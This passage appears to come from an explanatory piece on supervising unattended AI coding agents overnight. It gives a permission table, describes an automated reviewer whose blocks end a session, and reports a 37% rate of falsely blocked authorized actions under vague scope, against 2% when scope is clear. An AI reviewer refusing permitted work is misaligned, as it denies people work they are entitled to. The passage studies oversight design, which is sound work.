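| Start jobs in the agent's own namespace, on up to 8 GPUs | Allow |
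| Restart Ana's run from a checkpoint | Allow up to three times |
| Delete the agent's own output | Allow, with a soft delete |
| Delete Ana's checkpoints or anyone else's jobs | Refuse, and add the request to a list for the morning |

Ana can review the whole list at once, which takes less time than answering each request as it arrives. Parkinson and colleagues' untested design has a similar feature, which combines requests that exceed the agent's budget into a single question for the owner.

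An automated reviewer still works overnight, but Claude Code ends an unattended session after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In the independent test, 37% of authorized actions were falsely blocked when tasks were vaguely worded. At that rate, if each block were independent of the others, the agent would meet three in a row after about 30 reviewed actions on average. When the scope was stated clearly, the rate was 2%, and the agent would get through about 1,000 actions before reaching 20 blocks. Before she goes home, Ana should spend a minute telling the agent exactly which run, folders and jobs it may change.
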